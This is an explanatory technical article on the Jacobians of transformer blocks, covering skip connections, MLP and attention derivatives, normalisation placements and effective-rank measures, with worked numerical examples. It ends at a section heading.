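# Jacobian analysis of individual transformer blocks

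## What is the Jacobian of a transformer block?

A transformer is the type of neural network that underlies large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of similar layers called blocks. The Jacobian of a block is a matrix in which each entry is the rate at which one number in the block's output changes as one number in its input changes. It extends the ordinary derivative to functions with many inputs and outputs.

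A transformer block is a nonlinear function of thousands of variables, too complex to examine in full. Near any one input, however, the Jacobian approximates how small changes to the input change the output. Because the Jacobian is a matrix, we can analyze it with standard tools from linear algebra.

### The residual stream and the block

Each token's vector has the same number of entries, d, throughout the network. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with d = 4,096 and 32 blocks, and Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model with d = 2,560 and 42 blocks. Each block adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the contributions of all the blocks so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls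 this sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it.

A block has two sublayers. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weighted average of vectors computed from that token and the ones before it, with weights that also depend on the tokens. The second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that expands it, typically about fourfold, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix that brings the vector back to length d.

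Two further components matter for the derivative. The skip connection carries a sublayer's input past the sublayer unchanged, and the sublayer's own result joins it by addition. Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size; the common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. For a single token with incoming vector x, and with the other tokens held fixed for the moment, the block computes

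y = x + Attn(Norm(x))

z = y + MLP(Norm(y))

and z goes on to the next block. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, calls this arrangement, with normalisation at the entrance to each sublayer, the canonical one today. Engineers know it as Pre-Norm. The original transformer of 2017 used Post-Norm, in which normalisation acts after the addition, on Norm(x + f(x)). The difference is visible in the derivative. Under Pre-Norm the incoming vector reaches the output untouched, whereas under Post-Norm even the skipped part goes through the normalisation. The formulas below assume Pre-Norm.

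### Changes in the output, and the output itself

Write f for the whole block, x for its input and e for a small change to that input. The Jacobian J is the matrix that satisfies

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + Je

with an error that shrinks faster than e does. J depends on x, so a block has a different Jacobian at every input. For one token in Llama 3.1 8B it is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with nearly 17 million entries.

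The formula includes the output f(x) as a separate term, which is computed without J. For example, if f(x) = x² and x = 3, the derivative is 6, so the estimate for an input of 3.01 is 9 + 6 × 0.01 = 9.06, close to the true value of 9.0601. Multiplying the derivative by the input gives 18, while the output at x = 3 is 9.

The same thing is clearer in the MLP sublayer of a Pre-Norm transformer, which outputs y + MLP(Norm(y)). RMSNorm discards the length of its input, so making y one per cent longer leaves Norm(y) and the MLP's contribution unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero. Only the skip connection responds to a change in the direction of y, so J times y is y, without anything the MLP added to the output.

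Some published arguments write the output as a matrix times the input, a step that does not follow from the definition of the Jacobian. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) do this in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* to try to explain why token vectors grow from layer to layer, and they present the argument as holding under certain assumptions.

### Separating the skip connection from the update

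Because the block adds its result to its input, the derivative splits in the same way. The skip connection contributes the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is, and the rest of the block contributes a matrix R:

J = I + R

J is the full Jacobian and R the update Jacobian. Each sublayer has the same form, I + R_attn for attention and I + R_mlp for the MLP, with the derivative of the normalisation inside R. The chain rule of calculus turns a composition of functions into a product of their Jacobians, so for one token the block as a whole is

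J = (I + R_mlp)(I + R_attn) = I + R_attn + R_mlp + R_mlp R_attn

The order of the factors matters. Attention acts first, so its factor is on the right. R_mlp is the derivative at y, the vector after attention's output is added, not at x.

The four terms are the four ways a small change in the input can reach the output. It can skip both sublayers, pass through attention alone, pass through the MLP alone, or pass through attention and then the MLP. With single numbers in place of matrices, R_attn = 0.5 and R_mlp = 0.2 give 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, which is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1. The update Jacobian of a whole block is everything except the identity, so it includes the product term as well as the two sublayers' update Jacobians. The product term is negligible only if the sublayers respond weakly.

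Everett applies the same expansion to an entire stack. A path can take either the skip connection or the update at each of the L blocks, so the product expands into 2ᴸ paths, more than four billion for L = 32. She sorts the paths by how many updates they take. In her networks, which contain only MLP blocks and have random weights, short paths that run mostly along skip connections account for most of the magnitude of the total.

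The literature has no common notation, which can mislead readers. Fernando and Guitchounts write J for the full Jacobian and R for the Jacobian minus the identity. Aubry and colleagues write J for the Jacobian without the skip connection, as does Everett for the branch of her blocks. If a published J is close to the identity matrix, then under the first convention the block's update barely responds to small changes in the input, though the update itself may be large. Under the second, the update changes by about as much as the input does, and in the same direction, so the block roughly doubles a small change.

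### A grid of matrices for a sequence of tokens

So far the other tokens have stood still. In a real text, attention makes the output for one token depend on the inputs of others, and each such pair has a Jacobian of its own. For N tokens the complete derivative is an N by N grid in which every cell is a d by d matrix. Language models use causal masking, which prevents attention from drawing on later tokens, so a cell is zero whenever its input token comes after its output token. With three tokens the grid looks like this:

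| | Change to token 1's input | Change to token 2's input | Change to token 3's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on token 1's output | J(1,1) | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on token 2's output | J(2,1) | J(2,2) | 0 |
| Effect on token 3's output | J(3,1) | J(3,2) | J(3,3) |

The cells on the diagonal are same-token Jacobians and the cells below it are cross-token Jacobians. For 1,000 tokens the grid has a million cells, of which 499,500 are zero. At d = 4,096 the full matrix has more than four million rows and as many columns, which is too large to store. The workarounds affect what researchers measure.

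Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, draw the line between the components accordingly. Normalisation and the MLP act on each token independently, so one d by d matrix per token describes them completely, while attention needs the whole grid. An MLP sublayer's grid has non-zero cells on the diagonal only, and so does the skip connection's. The MLP still leaves its mark on the cross-token cells of the block. For two different tokens i and j, with j the earlier, the chain rule gives

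J(i,j) = (I + R_mlp(i)) R_attn(i,j)

Here R_attn(i,j) is attention's response at token i to a change at token j, and R_mlp(i) is the MLP's update Jacobian at token i. The MLP transforms what attention brings from another token, but the cell is zero if attention brings nothing. The cell has no standalone identity term because the skip connection doesn't carry information between tokens.

### Singular values and eigenvalues

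The singular value decomposition is the usual way to summarize a matrix with millions of entries. Every matrix A can be written as A = UΣVᵀ (*An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities*, 2015), where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, called the singular values. A change along the k-th column of V (a right singular vector) comes out along the k-th column of U (a left singular vector), with its length multiplied by σₖ. The largest singular value, σ₁, is the spectral norm, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

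A two-dimensional example shows all of this. The matrix A with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) is a Jacobian that a small MLP can produce. Its singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, which has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1) and eigenvalues 3 + √5 and 3 − √5, so σ₁ ≈ 2.29 and σ₂ ≈ 0.87. A maps a circle of radius 1 to an ellipse with half-axes σ₁ and σ₂. The input direction it stretches most is (0.97, 0.23), about 13 degrees above the horizontal axis, and it maps this to the direction (0.85, 0.53), at about 32 degrees. A therefore rotates this direction as well as stretching it, and the rotation can't be determined from the singular values alone.

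An eigenvector is a nonzero vector that a matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. Here A sends (1, 1) to (2, 2) and (0, 1) to itself, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 1. Eigenvectors make sense for a block's Jacobian because the block's input and output are in the same space, the residual stream. The spectral norm of A, 2.29, is larger than either eigenvalue because the two eigenvectors are not perpendicular. Such a matrix, called non-normal, can amplify some inputs in a single application by more than its eigenvalues suggest. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which mean that the matrix rotates a plane. A quarter turn has singular values of 1 and 1, like the identity, but its eigenvalues are i and −i.

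The skip connection affects these summaries unequally. Adding I raises every eigenvalue by exactly 1: those of I + A are 3 and 2. Singular values follow no such rule, as Jaca and colleagues point out, because the squared length of the result contains a cross term between the change and the update's response to it:

‖(I + R)e‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖Re‖² + 2eᵀRe

In the example, the singular values of I + A are 3.26 and 1.84, slightly below the 3.29 and 1.87 obtained by adding 1 to those of A. The gap can be much larger. If R were −I, so that the update cancelled the incoming vector, the singular values of R would all be 1 and those of the full Jacobian would all be 0. The singular values of R therefore have to be computed from R itself.

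### Three ways to count directions

The ordinary rank of a matrix counts its non-zero singular values. For a trained network that number says little, since a singular value of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 100. Researchers therefore use softer counts, under the common name of effective rank. Three of them appear in work on Jacobians, and all three follow from one set of weights, the share of each squared singular value in the total:

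pₖ = σₖ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The table gives the formulas and their values for A, for I + A, and for a made-up 4,096-dimensional matrix that stretches one direction tenfold and leaves the other 4,095 at their original length.

| Measure | Formula | A | I + A | One direction × 10, the rest × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy measure | exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ) | 1.46 | 1.74 | about 3,760 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pₖ² = (Σ σₖ²)² / Σ σₖ⁴ | 1.29 | 1.58 | about 1,250 |
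| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ = Σ σₖ² / σ₁² | 1.15 | 1.32 | about 42 |

The three measures all equal K when K singular values are equal and the rest are zero. Otherwise, *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) proves that the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy measure, and that the stable rank never exceeds the participation ratio, because Σ pₖ² cannot be larger than p₁. The choice of measure hardly matters for a two-by-two matrix, but the matrix in the last column has about 40 effective directions or nearly all of its 4,096 depending on the measure, so an effective rank is close to meaningless unless its measure is named. That matrix is an identity with one strong direction added, which is the shape that a block with a large skip connection and a narrow update would produce.

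*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains that the participation ratio is appealing because it changes smoothly. It equals n when there are n equal eigenvalues and falls gradually toward n − 1 as one of them shrinks, whereas the ordinary rank stays at n until that eigenvalue reaches zero. The stable rank requires only two norms and barely changes when the matrix is slightly perturbed, but it lacks some properties of the ordinary rank. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) shows that part of a matrix can have a higher stable rank than the whole, and that multiplying by an invertible matrix, which never changes the ordinary rank, can change the stable rank drastically. For example, multiplying the two-by-two identity by a matrix that stretches one axis a hundredfold lowers its stable rank from 2 to 1.0001. The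 stable ranks of the two sublayers therefore do not determine that of the block.

The entropy measure has two versions. Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007) defines it using each singular value's share of their sum, and Everett does the same. Fernando and Guitchounts square the singular values first, which gives the large ones more weight and lowers the count. For A, the original version gives 1.80 and the squared version gives 1.46. That gap is wider than the one between the squared version and the participation ratio.

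### What researchers hope to learn

Fernando and Guitchounts use Jacobians to study how a disturbance at one layer grows, shrinks or changes direction as it passes through later layers, whereas most research on the inner workings of language models focuses on what individual components represent. They examine R alongside J because the identity term in J can hide what the block has learned. J may stretch all directions by similar amounts even when R stretches them extremely unevenly.

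Jaca and colleagues observe that a tiny change to a model's input can lead it to write a different text. To find out which components enlarge such a change and which limit it, they take derivatives of attention, the MLP, normalisation and the skip connection separately. Everett, who is interested in design, measures how much of the effective rank remains after a deep stack of MLP blocks before any training. She reports that this number predicts which networks will learn to classify images from CIFAR-10, a small standard dataset.

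Aubry and colleagues examine more than 30 language models to see whether block Jacobians at different layers and tokens share their leading singular vectors, when in training this sharing appears, and whether models with more of it score better on benchmarks.

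## What does the Jacobian of an MLP sublayer consist of?

The MLP is the simpler sublayer to differentiate, because its output for a token depends on that token's vector alone. Leaving normalisation aside for now, a plain MLP computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

where the function σ acts on each entry separately. The entries between the two matrices are the neurons. Neuron i has an input vector aᵢ, which is row i of W_in, and an output vector bᵢ, which is column i of W_out. It takes the dot product zᵢ of aᵢ and x, and adds σ(zᵢ) times bᵢ to the MLP's output.

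A small change e to x changes zᵢ by aᵢ·e. That changes σ(zᵢ) by about σ′(zᵢ)(aᵢ·e), where σ′ is the slope of σ, and the output moves by this amount along bᵢ. Summing over the neurons gives the Jacobian of the MLP alone, without skip connection or normalisation. Call it M:

M = W_out diag(σ′(z)) W_in = Σᵢ σ′(zᵢ) bᵢaᵢᵀ

Here diag(σ′(z)) is the diagonal matrix of the slopes. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), a paper on steering models by editing their activations, obtains M from a Taylor expansion. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) derives it entry by entry for GPT-2-style MLPs. A bias added to z affects M only through the slopes, and a bias added to the output does not affect it.

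The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ are fixed after training, so M differs between two tokens only because the slopes differ. The input therefore changes only the weight of each rank-one term in M.

### A two-input example with ReLU

The ReLU function returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is 1 or 0. Take three neurons with input vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and output vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), with no bias. At x = (1, −0.5) the dot products are 1, −0.5 and 0.5, so neurons 1 and 3 are active. Their terms add up to M with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), which is the matrix A from the discussion of singular values. At x = (−0.5, 1) neurons 2 and 3 are active, and M has rows (0, 0) and (1, 2).

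Three lines, one per neuron, cut the plane into six regions:

| Region | Active neurons | Rows of M | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | 1, 2, 3 | (2, 0), (1, 2) | 2 |
| x₁ > 0 > x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 0 | 1, 3 | (2, 0), (1, 1) | 2 |
| x₁ > 0 > x₂, x₁ + x₂ < 0 | 1 | (2, 0), (0, 0) | 1 |
| x₂ > 0 > x₁, x₁ + x₂ > 0 | 2, 3 | (0, 0), (1, 2) | 1 |
| x₂ > 0 > x₁, x₁ + x₂ < 0 | 2 | (0, 0), (0, 1) | 1 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | none | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 |

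Within a region, no slope changes, so M is constant and the linear approximation is exact. At a boundary, one neuron's whole term appears or disappears, so M jumps.

In this example, M times x equals the output, and both are (2, 0.5) at x = (1, −0.5). The equality holds because a ReLU MLP without biases doubles its output when its input doubles. Adding a bias or normalisation breaks the equality.

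GELU and SiLU are smooth functions that resemble ReLU. Their slopes pass gradually from near 0 to near 1, so M varies continuously. With GELU in place of ReLU, M at (1, −0.5) has rows (2.17, 0) and (0.87, 1.00), which is close to the ReLU matrix. At (−0.5, 1) the rows are (0.27, 0) and (0.87, 1.95). Neuron 1, which was inactive under ReLU, now has a slope of 0.13, so M has rank two. Its singular values are 2.14 and 0.24, however, so it is still close to a rank-one matrix.

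### How the neurons' terms combine

The rank of M is at most d and at most the number of neurons with nonzero slope. It can be lower than both. For example, two neurons are active at (−0.5, 1), but the rank is one because they share an output direction.

Everett calculates when the bound stops limiting the rank of M for random weights. With such weights, ReLU switches off about half of the neurons, so an MLP needs a hidden width of at least 2d for M to have full rank. At exactly 2d, the smallest singular values are still close to zero. At the usual 4d, random matrix theory predicts that the rows of W_in for the active neurons, suitably scaled, have singular values between 0.29 and 1.71. The corresponding thresholds for GELU and SiLU are about 2.2d and 2.6d, although at small widths these functions keep a higher effective rank than ReLU because they weaken directions without deleting them.

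The theory assumes that W_in and W_out have unrelated singular vectors, but training could align them. Everett checked the 24 MLPs of GPT-2 Medium. Averaged over all directions, the two matrices were no more aligned than random ones, but the top and bottom 20 directions were more aligned. The theory should therefore describe the bulk of a trained MLP's responses better than the strongest ones.

The overall size of M also depends on how terms combine. The sum of its squared singular values is

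Σᵢ Σⱼ σ′(zᵢ)σ′(zⱼ)(aᵢ·aⱼ)(bᵢ·bⱼ)

At (1, −0.5) the two active neurons have perpendicular output vectors, so the cross terms are zero and the sum is 4 + 2 = 6. At (−0.5, 1) the neurons contribute 1 and 2, and the cross terms add 2, for a total of 5. Jaca and colleagues drop the cross terms, arguing that in a wide layer their signs vary and they largely cancel. Their estimate therefore needs only the sizes of the weight matrices and the average squared slope. A version for gated MLPs closely matched the exact values across the layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

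Signs also matter once the skip connection is included. If a neuron with slope 1 has input vector (1, 0) and output vector (−0.4, 0), the full Jacobian shrinks a change along the first axis to 0.6 of its size. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classifies neurons by such relations between their weight vectors. One class, depletion neurons, removes a direction from the residual stream.

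### Gated MLPs

Llama and OLMo, an open research model, use a gated MLP known as SwiGLU, and Gemma uses a close relative with GELU in place of SiLU. A gated neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector and an up vector. Write g and u for their dot products with x. The neuron adds SiLU(g) × u times its output vector, where SiLU(g) is g multiplied by a sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1. In matrix form,

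MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The product rule gives two terms, as Jaca and colleagues show:

M = W_down [diag(s) W_up + diag(t) W_gate]

with s = SiLU(g) and t = u × SiLU′(g) for each neuron. The term in s holds the gate at its current value and lets u change. The term in t, the gate's sensitivity, holds u and lets the gate change.

Both terms of a neuron share one output vector, so each neuron still contributes a matrix of rank one and the bound on rank still holds. The input direction is now s times the up vector plus t times the gate vector, so it changes from token to token. With g = 2 and u = 3, for instance, s is 1.76 and t is 3.27, so the neuron responds mostly along its gate vector. A neuron can also add nothing to the output at an input and still contribute strongly to the Jacobian there. This happens with g = 2 and u = 0, where s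 is still 1.76.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a neuron's up vector by a positive number and dividing its output vector by the same number leaves the MLP's function, and therefore M, unchanged. The length of either vector alone is thus arbitrary, and neurons can be safely compared only by their complete terms.

Gating also changes how M scales. The slopes of ReLU never exceed 1, but in a gated MLP both s and t can grow in proportion to x, because SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tested whether models need this range of large g. Suppressing it in trained models made them worse, but small models trained from the start with a gate that closes again at large g performed within about 0.1 per cent of SwiGLU. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) proves that with a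 normalisation layer in front of such an MLP, the bound on its Jacobian is fixed instead of growing with the input.

### The derivative of normalisation

RMSNorm divides x by r = RMS(x), which is ‖x‖/√d. Because r itself depends on x, the quotient rule gives two terms, I/r and −xxᵀ/(dr³). Since dr² = ‖x‖², they combine to

J_norm = (1/r)(I − x̂x̂ᵀ), with x̂ = x/‖x‖

The matrix in brackets is a projection that removes the part of a change that lies along x, and the factor 1/r rescales the rest. The projection appears because RMSNorm discards the length of its input, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proved when it introduced the method. RMSNorm usually has a learned gain for each entry, which multiplies J_norm from the left, as derived in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025). LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts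 the mean of the entries, so its derivative removes the all-ones direction too.

Under Pre-Norm, the update Jacobian of the MLP sublayer is R_mlp = M J_norm, where M is the Jacobian of the MLP evaluated at the normalised vector. In the ReLU example at x = (1, −0.5), the root mean square r of x is 0.79, and R_mlp has rows (0.51, 1.01) and (0.76, 1.52).

R_mlp sends the current activation x to zero. In the example, the first row gives 0.51 × 1 − 1.01 × 0.5, which is 0 up to rounding, and so does the second row. This is why the sublayer's full Jacobian maps x to itself. Every right singular vector of R_mlp with a non-zero singular value must therefore be perpendicular to x. The argument does not depend on any property of the MLP, so it also applies to a normalised attention sublayer. It does not apply to the whole block, because attention moves the vector from x to y before the MLP acts, and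 R_mlp then sends y, rather than x, to zero.

In practice, the zero is approximate because LayerNorm adds a small constant ε to the variance s of the entries before taking the square root. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) includes this constant, which gives a change along the current centred activation a relative weight of ε/(s + ε). With s = 1 and ε = 0.00001, that weight is about one part in 100,000.

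R_mlp also shrinks as the activation grows. Doubling x doubles r but leaves Norm(x) unchanged, so every slope and gate stays the same and R_mlp halves. At x = (2, −1), the rows in the example are (0.25, 0.51) and (0.38, 0.76). The same holds for a gated MLP after a normalisation layer, even though the gated MLP's own Jacobian grows with its input.

In Everett's random networks, the residual stream grows roughly as the square root of depth, so the update Jacobian at block 36 is about a third of its size at block 4. She suggests this decay may be one reason the deep layers of trained Pre-Norm models contribute little. In a trained model, though, the weights and gains can be larger in later layers, and Jaca and colleagues found that the MLP's own stretching, measured without normalisation, increases toward the end of the network.

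### Other placements of normalisation

Both consequences depend on where normalisation is applied. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) describes four arrangements, and Everett adds Output-Norm, which normalises only the sublayer's output. Each J_norm in the table is the derivative of the corresponding normalisation, evaluated at its input.

| Placement | Sublayer output | Full Jacobian | Change along x, for a ReLU MLP without biases |
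|---|---|---|---|
| Before (Pre-Norm) | x + f(Norm(x)) | I + M J_norm | Unchanged |
| After the MLP (Output-Norm) | x + Norm(f(x)) | I + J_norm M | Unchanged |
| Both sides of the MLP (peri-norm) | x + Norm(f(Norm(x))) | I + J_norm M J_norm | Unchanged |
| After the addition (Post-Norm) | Norm(x + f(x)) | J_norm (I + M) | Removed |
| Before the MLP and after the addition (double-norm) | Norm(x + f(Norm(x))) | J_norm (I + M J_norm) | Rescaled, minus the part along the sum |

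Where a normalisation acts on the MLP's input, the update ignores changes along x whatever the MLP computes. Under Output-Norm, whether the update ignores them depends on the MLP. Output-Norm's projection always removes the direction of the MLP's own result, so a change in x can turn the update but cannot lengthen it. A bias-free ReLU MLP maps a change along x to a change along its result, which normalisation then cancels. With biases or gates, some of the change usually gets through. The update Jacobian under Output-Norm also shrinks as x grows. For a bias-free ReLU MLP, doubling x leaves M unchanged but doubles the MLP's result, which halves J_norm and so the update Jacobian. Everett finds the same trend with depth in her random networks, where the stream grows under Output-Norm as it does under Pre-Norm and the update becomes small relative to the skipped part. Peri-Norm has both projections,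 and its update Jacobian halves when x doubles, whatever the MLP computes.

Post-Norm alters the skip connection. In the ReLU example, x + f(x) is (3, 0), and the full Jacobian has rows (0, 0) and (0.47, 0.94). It sends x = (1, −0.5) to zero, whereas the Pre-Norm Jacobian at the same point leaves x unchanged. For a LayerNorm in this position, Trochelmann and colleagues prove that the spectral norm of J_norm is at most the largest gain divided by the standard deviation of the entries of x + f(x). If the largest gain is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, normalisation at least halves every change that reaches it, whether through the skip connection or the MLP.

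The projection removes a direction at every sublayer, but it does not seem to cause the rank collapse in deep Post-Norm networks. Everett held the normalisation's scale constant when differentiating, which keeps the factor 1/r and drops the projection. The effective rank of the whole stack's Jacobian still collapsed, differing by at most 0.4 per cent of full rank from the result with the projection. She attributes the collapse to Post-Norm resetting the size of the stream after every block, so the update never becomes small relative to the skipped part and each block keeps losing rank.

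Trochelmann and colleagues observed a related failure during training. In a 12-layer Post-Norm transformer with a high learning rate, the variance of the activations grew while the token vectors converged on one direction, and training then diverged. They addressed this by combining double-norm with a small multiplier on each sublayer's output and a penalty on variance above 1. At its best learning rate, the modified model reached a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text; lower is better) of 19.08 on held-out text, compared with 20.24 for a Pre-Norm model in the style of GPT-2 and 24.81 for plain Post-Norm.

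## What does the Jacobian of an attention sublayer consist of?

An attention sublayer adds up the outputs of several parallel heads, each with its own weight matrices. Its Jacobian is the sum of the heads' Jacobians, so we can work out one head and add the others later. As with the MLP, we handle normalisation last. Until then, xⱼ is token j's vector as it enters the head.

From each xⱼ the head computes a query qⱼ = W_Q xⱼ, a key kⱼ = W_K xⱼ and a value vⱼ = W_V xⱼ, all of length d_k. To produce the output for token i, it scores every source token j, meaning token i itself and the tokens before it:

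sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d_k

The softmax function turns the scores into weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

The head averages the values with these weights, v̄ᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, and a matrix W_O with d rows and d_k columns maps the average back to the residual stream.

### The value, key and query paths

The value path is the part of the Jacobian computed with the attention weights held constant. Along this path, a small change e to source token j changes its value vector by W_V e, which changes the output at position i by aᵢⱼ W_O W_V e.

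The key and query paths run through the weights. If the scores change by small amounts δsᵢⱼ, the weights change by

δaᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ (δsᵢⱼ − Σₗ aᵢₗ δsᵢₗ)

so a weight grows only if its score rises by more than the weighted average. Multiplying by the values and summing, the output moves by

W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (vⱼ − v̄ᵢ) δsᵢⱼ

A change to token j's key alters the single score sᵢⱼ, by qᵢ·W_K e / √d_k. A change to token i's query alters all of its scores at once, each by kⱼ·W_Q e / √d_k. Substituting these gives the three parts of the head's Jacobian:

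| Path | Contribution | Source tokens it applies to | Rank at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | aᵢⱼ W_O W_V | All | d_k |
| Key | (aᵢⱼ/√d_k) W_O (vⱼ − v̄ᵢ)(W_Kᵀqᵢ)ᵀ | All | 1 |
| Query | (1/√d_k) W_O Cᵢ W_Q | Token i itself | d_k, or the number of source tokens minus 1 if that is smaller |

The matrix Cᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (vⱼ − v̄ᵢ)(kⱼ − k̄ᵢ)ᵀ is the covariance of values and keys, with the attention weights as probabilities and v̄ᵢ and k̄ᵢ as the weighted average value and key. It is large when source tokens with unusual keys also have unusual values. A small change in the query then shifts attention weight between tokens with very different values.

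A cross-token Jacobian therefore has a value part and a key part, and a same-token Jacobian also has a query part. The key part responds to only one input direction, W_Kᵀqᵢ, which is the same for every source token. Its output direction points from the average value toward the value of token j. If every source token changes by the same vector e, the key parts cancel exactly, because all the scores change by the same amount.

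Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove a lemma that gives the same decomposition in three terms. They change all the tokens at once, leave out W_O and combine the query and key matrices into one, A = W_KᵀW_Q/√d_k. With causal masking, their sums stop at token i. They also show that a bias added to the queries enters the key path, whereas a bias added to the keys drops out because it shifts all of a token's scores equally.

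Llama and many other current models also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. These rotations are fixed matrices, so the formulas keep their form, but the input direction of the key path varies with the distance between the two tokens.

### A head of width one

With d_k = 1, queries, keys and values are single numbers. Suppose that token 2 has the query 1, that tokens 1 and 2 have the keys 2.2 and 0 and the values 1 and 0, and that W_O is 1. The scores are 2.2 and 0, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the output is 0.9. The derivatives of that output are:

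| Quantity that changes | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Key | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Query | not applicable | 0.20 |

Raising token 2's key lowers the output, because it shifts weight toward a value below the average. Doubling the query to 2 changes the weights to 0.988 and 0.012. The key derivatives shrink to ±0.024 and the query derivative falls to 0.026, while the value derivative for token 1 rises to 0.988.

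In the limit, attention is one-hot, so one source token has all the weight. The average value then equals that token's value, so vⱼ − v̄ᵢ is zero for it, and aᵢⱼ is zero for every other token. The key and query paths therefore vanish. The head's Jacobian is W_O W_V for that source token and zero for the rest, and it contains no information about why that token got the weight. This is always the case for the first token of a text, because it can attend only to itself. Both paths also vanish if all the source tokens have the same value, whatever their weights.

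### Limits on the rank

All three paths end in W_O, which has d_k columns, so a head's Jacobian between any two tokens has rank at most d_k. GPT-2 has 12 heads and d = 768, so d_k is 64 and each head can write to at most one twelfth of the residual stream's dimensions.

For the whole sublayer, the rank is at most the number of heads times d_k, which in GPT-2 is 768, the same as the model dimension. This bound therefore doesn't restrict the sum over heads, although the effective rank can be much lower if the heads' outputs overlap or if a few heads contribute most of the sum.

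Some models have a tighter limit because groups of heads share key and value matrices. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads of width 128 but only eight value matrices. Heads that share a W_V respond to the same 128 input dimensions, so their value paths together have rank at most 128, and all the value paths together have rank at most 1,024. Each head's key path adds at most 1 to the rank, so a cross-token Jacobian of the attention sublayer has rank at most 1,056 out of 4,096. The limit does not apply to same-token Jacobians because their query paths use 32 separate query matrices.

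Normalisation barely affects these counts. The update Jacobian R_attn(i,j) is the sum of the heads' matrices multiplied on the right by J_norm at token j, and J_norm removes only one input direction.

### The softmax Jacobian

The key and query paths share a factor, the derivative of the weights with respect to the scores. For one output token with weights a = (a₁, a₂, …), the formula for δa above gives the matrix

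S = diag(a) − aaᵀ

The query path is then W_O V S Kᵀ W_Q/√d_k, where the columns of V and K are the source tokens' values and keys.

The spectral norm of S never exceeds 1/2. For a vector u of length 1,

uᵀSu = Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ² − (Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ)²

which is the variance of the entries of u when entry j has probability aⱼ. S is symmetric and no variance is negative, so the largest value of this expression is the spectral norm. A quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, and two entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2. The variance is therefore at most 2/4. Many earlier analyses used the looser value of 1, according to Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*.

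For two source tokens with weights p and 1 − p, S is p(1 − p) times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its norm is 2p(1 − p). The norm is 0.5, its maximum, for weights of (0.5, 0.5), 0.18 for (0.9, 0.1), and 0 for one-hot weights.

With more source tokens, the norm has no such simple formula, but Yudin and colleagues prove that it is at most p(1 − p + r), where p is the largest weight and r the second largest. The table compares this bound with the older bounds 2p(1 − p) and p.

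| Weights | Norm of S | p(1 − p + r) | 2p(1 − p) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 equal weights | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

On images processed by ViT-L, a vision transformer that treats image patches as tokens, the new bound exceeded the true norm by 3.5 per cent on average. The bound 2p(1 − p) exceeded it by 85 per cent, and the bound p by a factor of about 20.

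The norm of S is small both for one-hot weights and for equal weights over many tokens, but only one-hot weights always eliminate the query path. With equal weights over N tokens, S shrinks as 1/N while V and K gain a column for each token. The product of the three matrices is the ordinary covariance of values and keys, which need not shrink as the text gets longer.

### Why attention has no global bound

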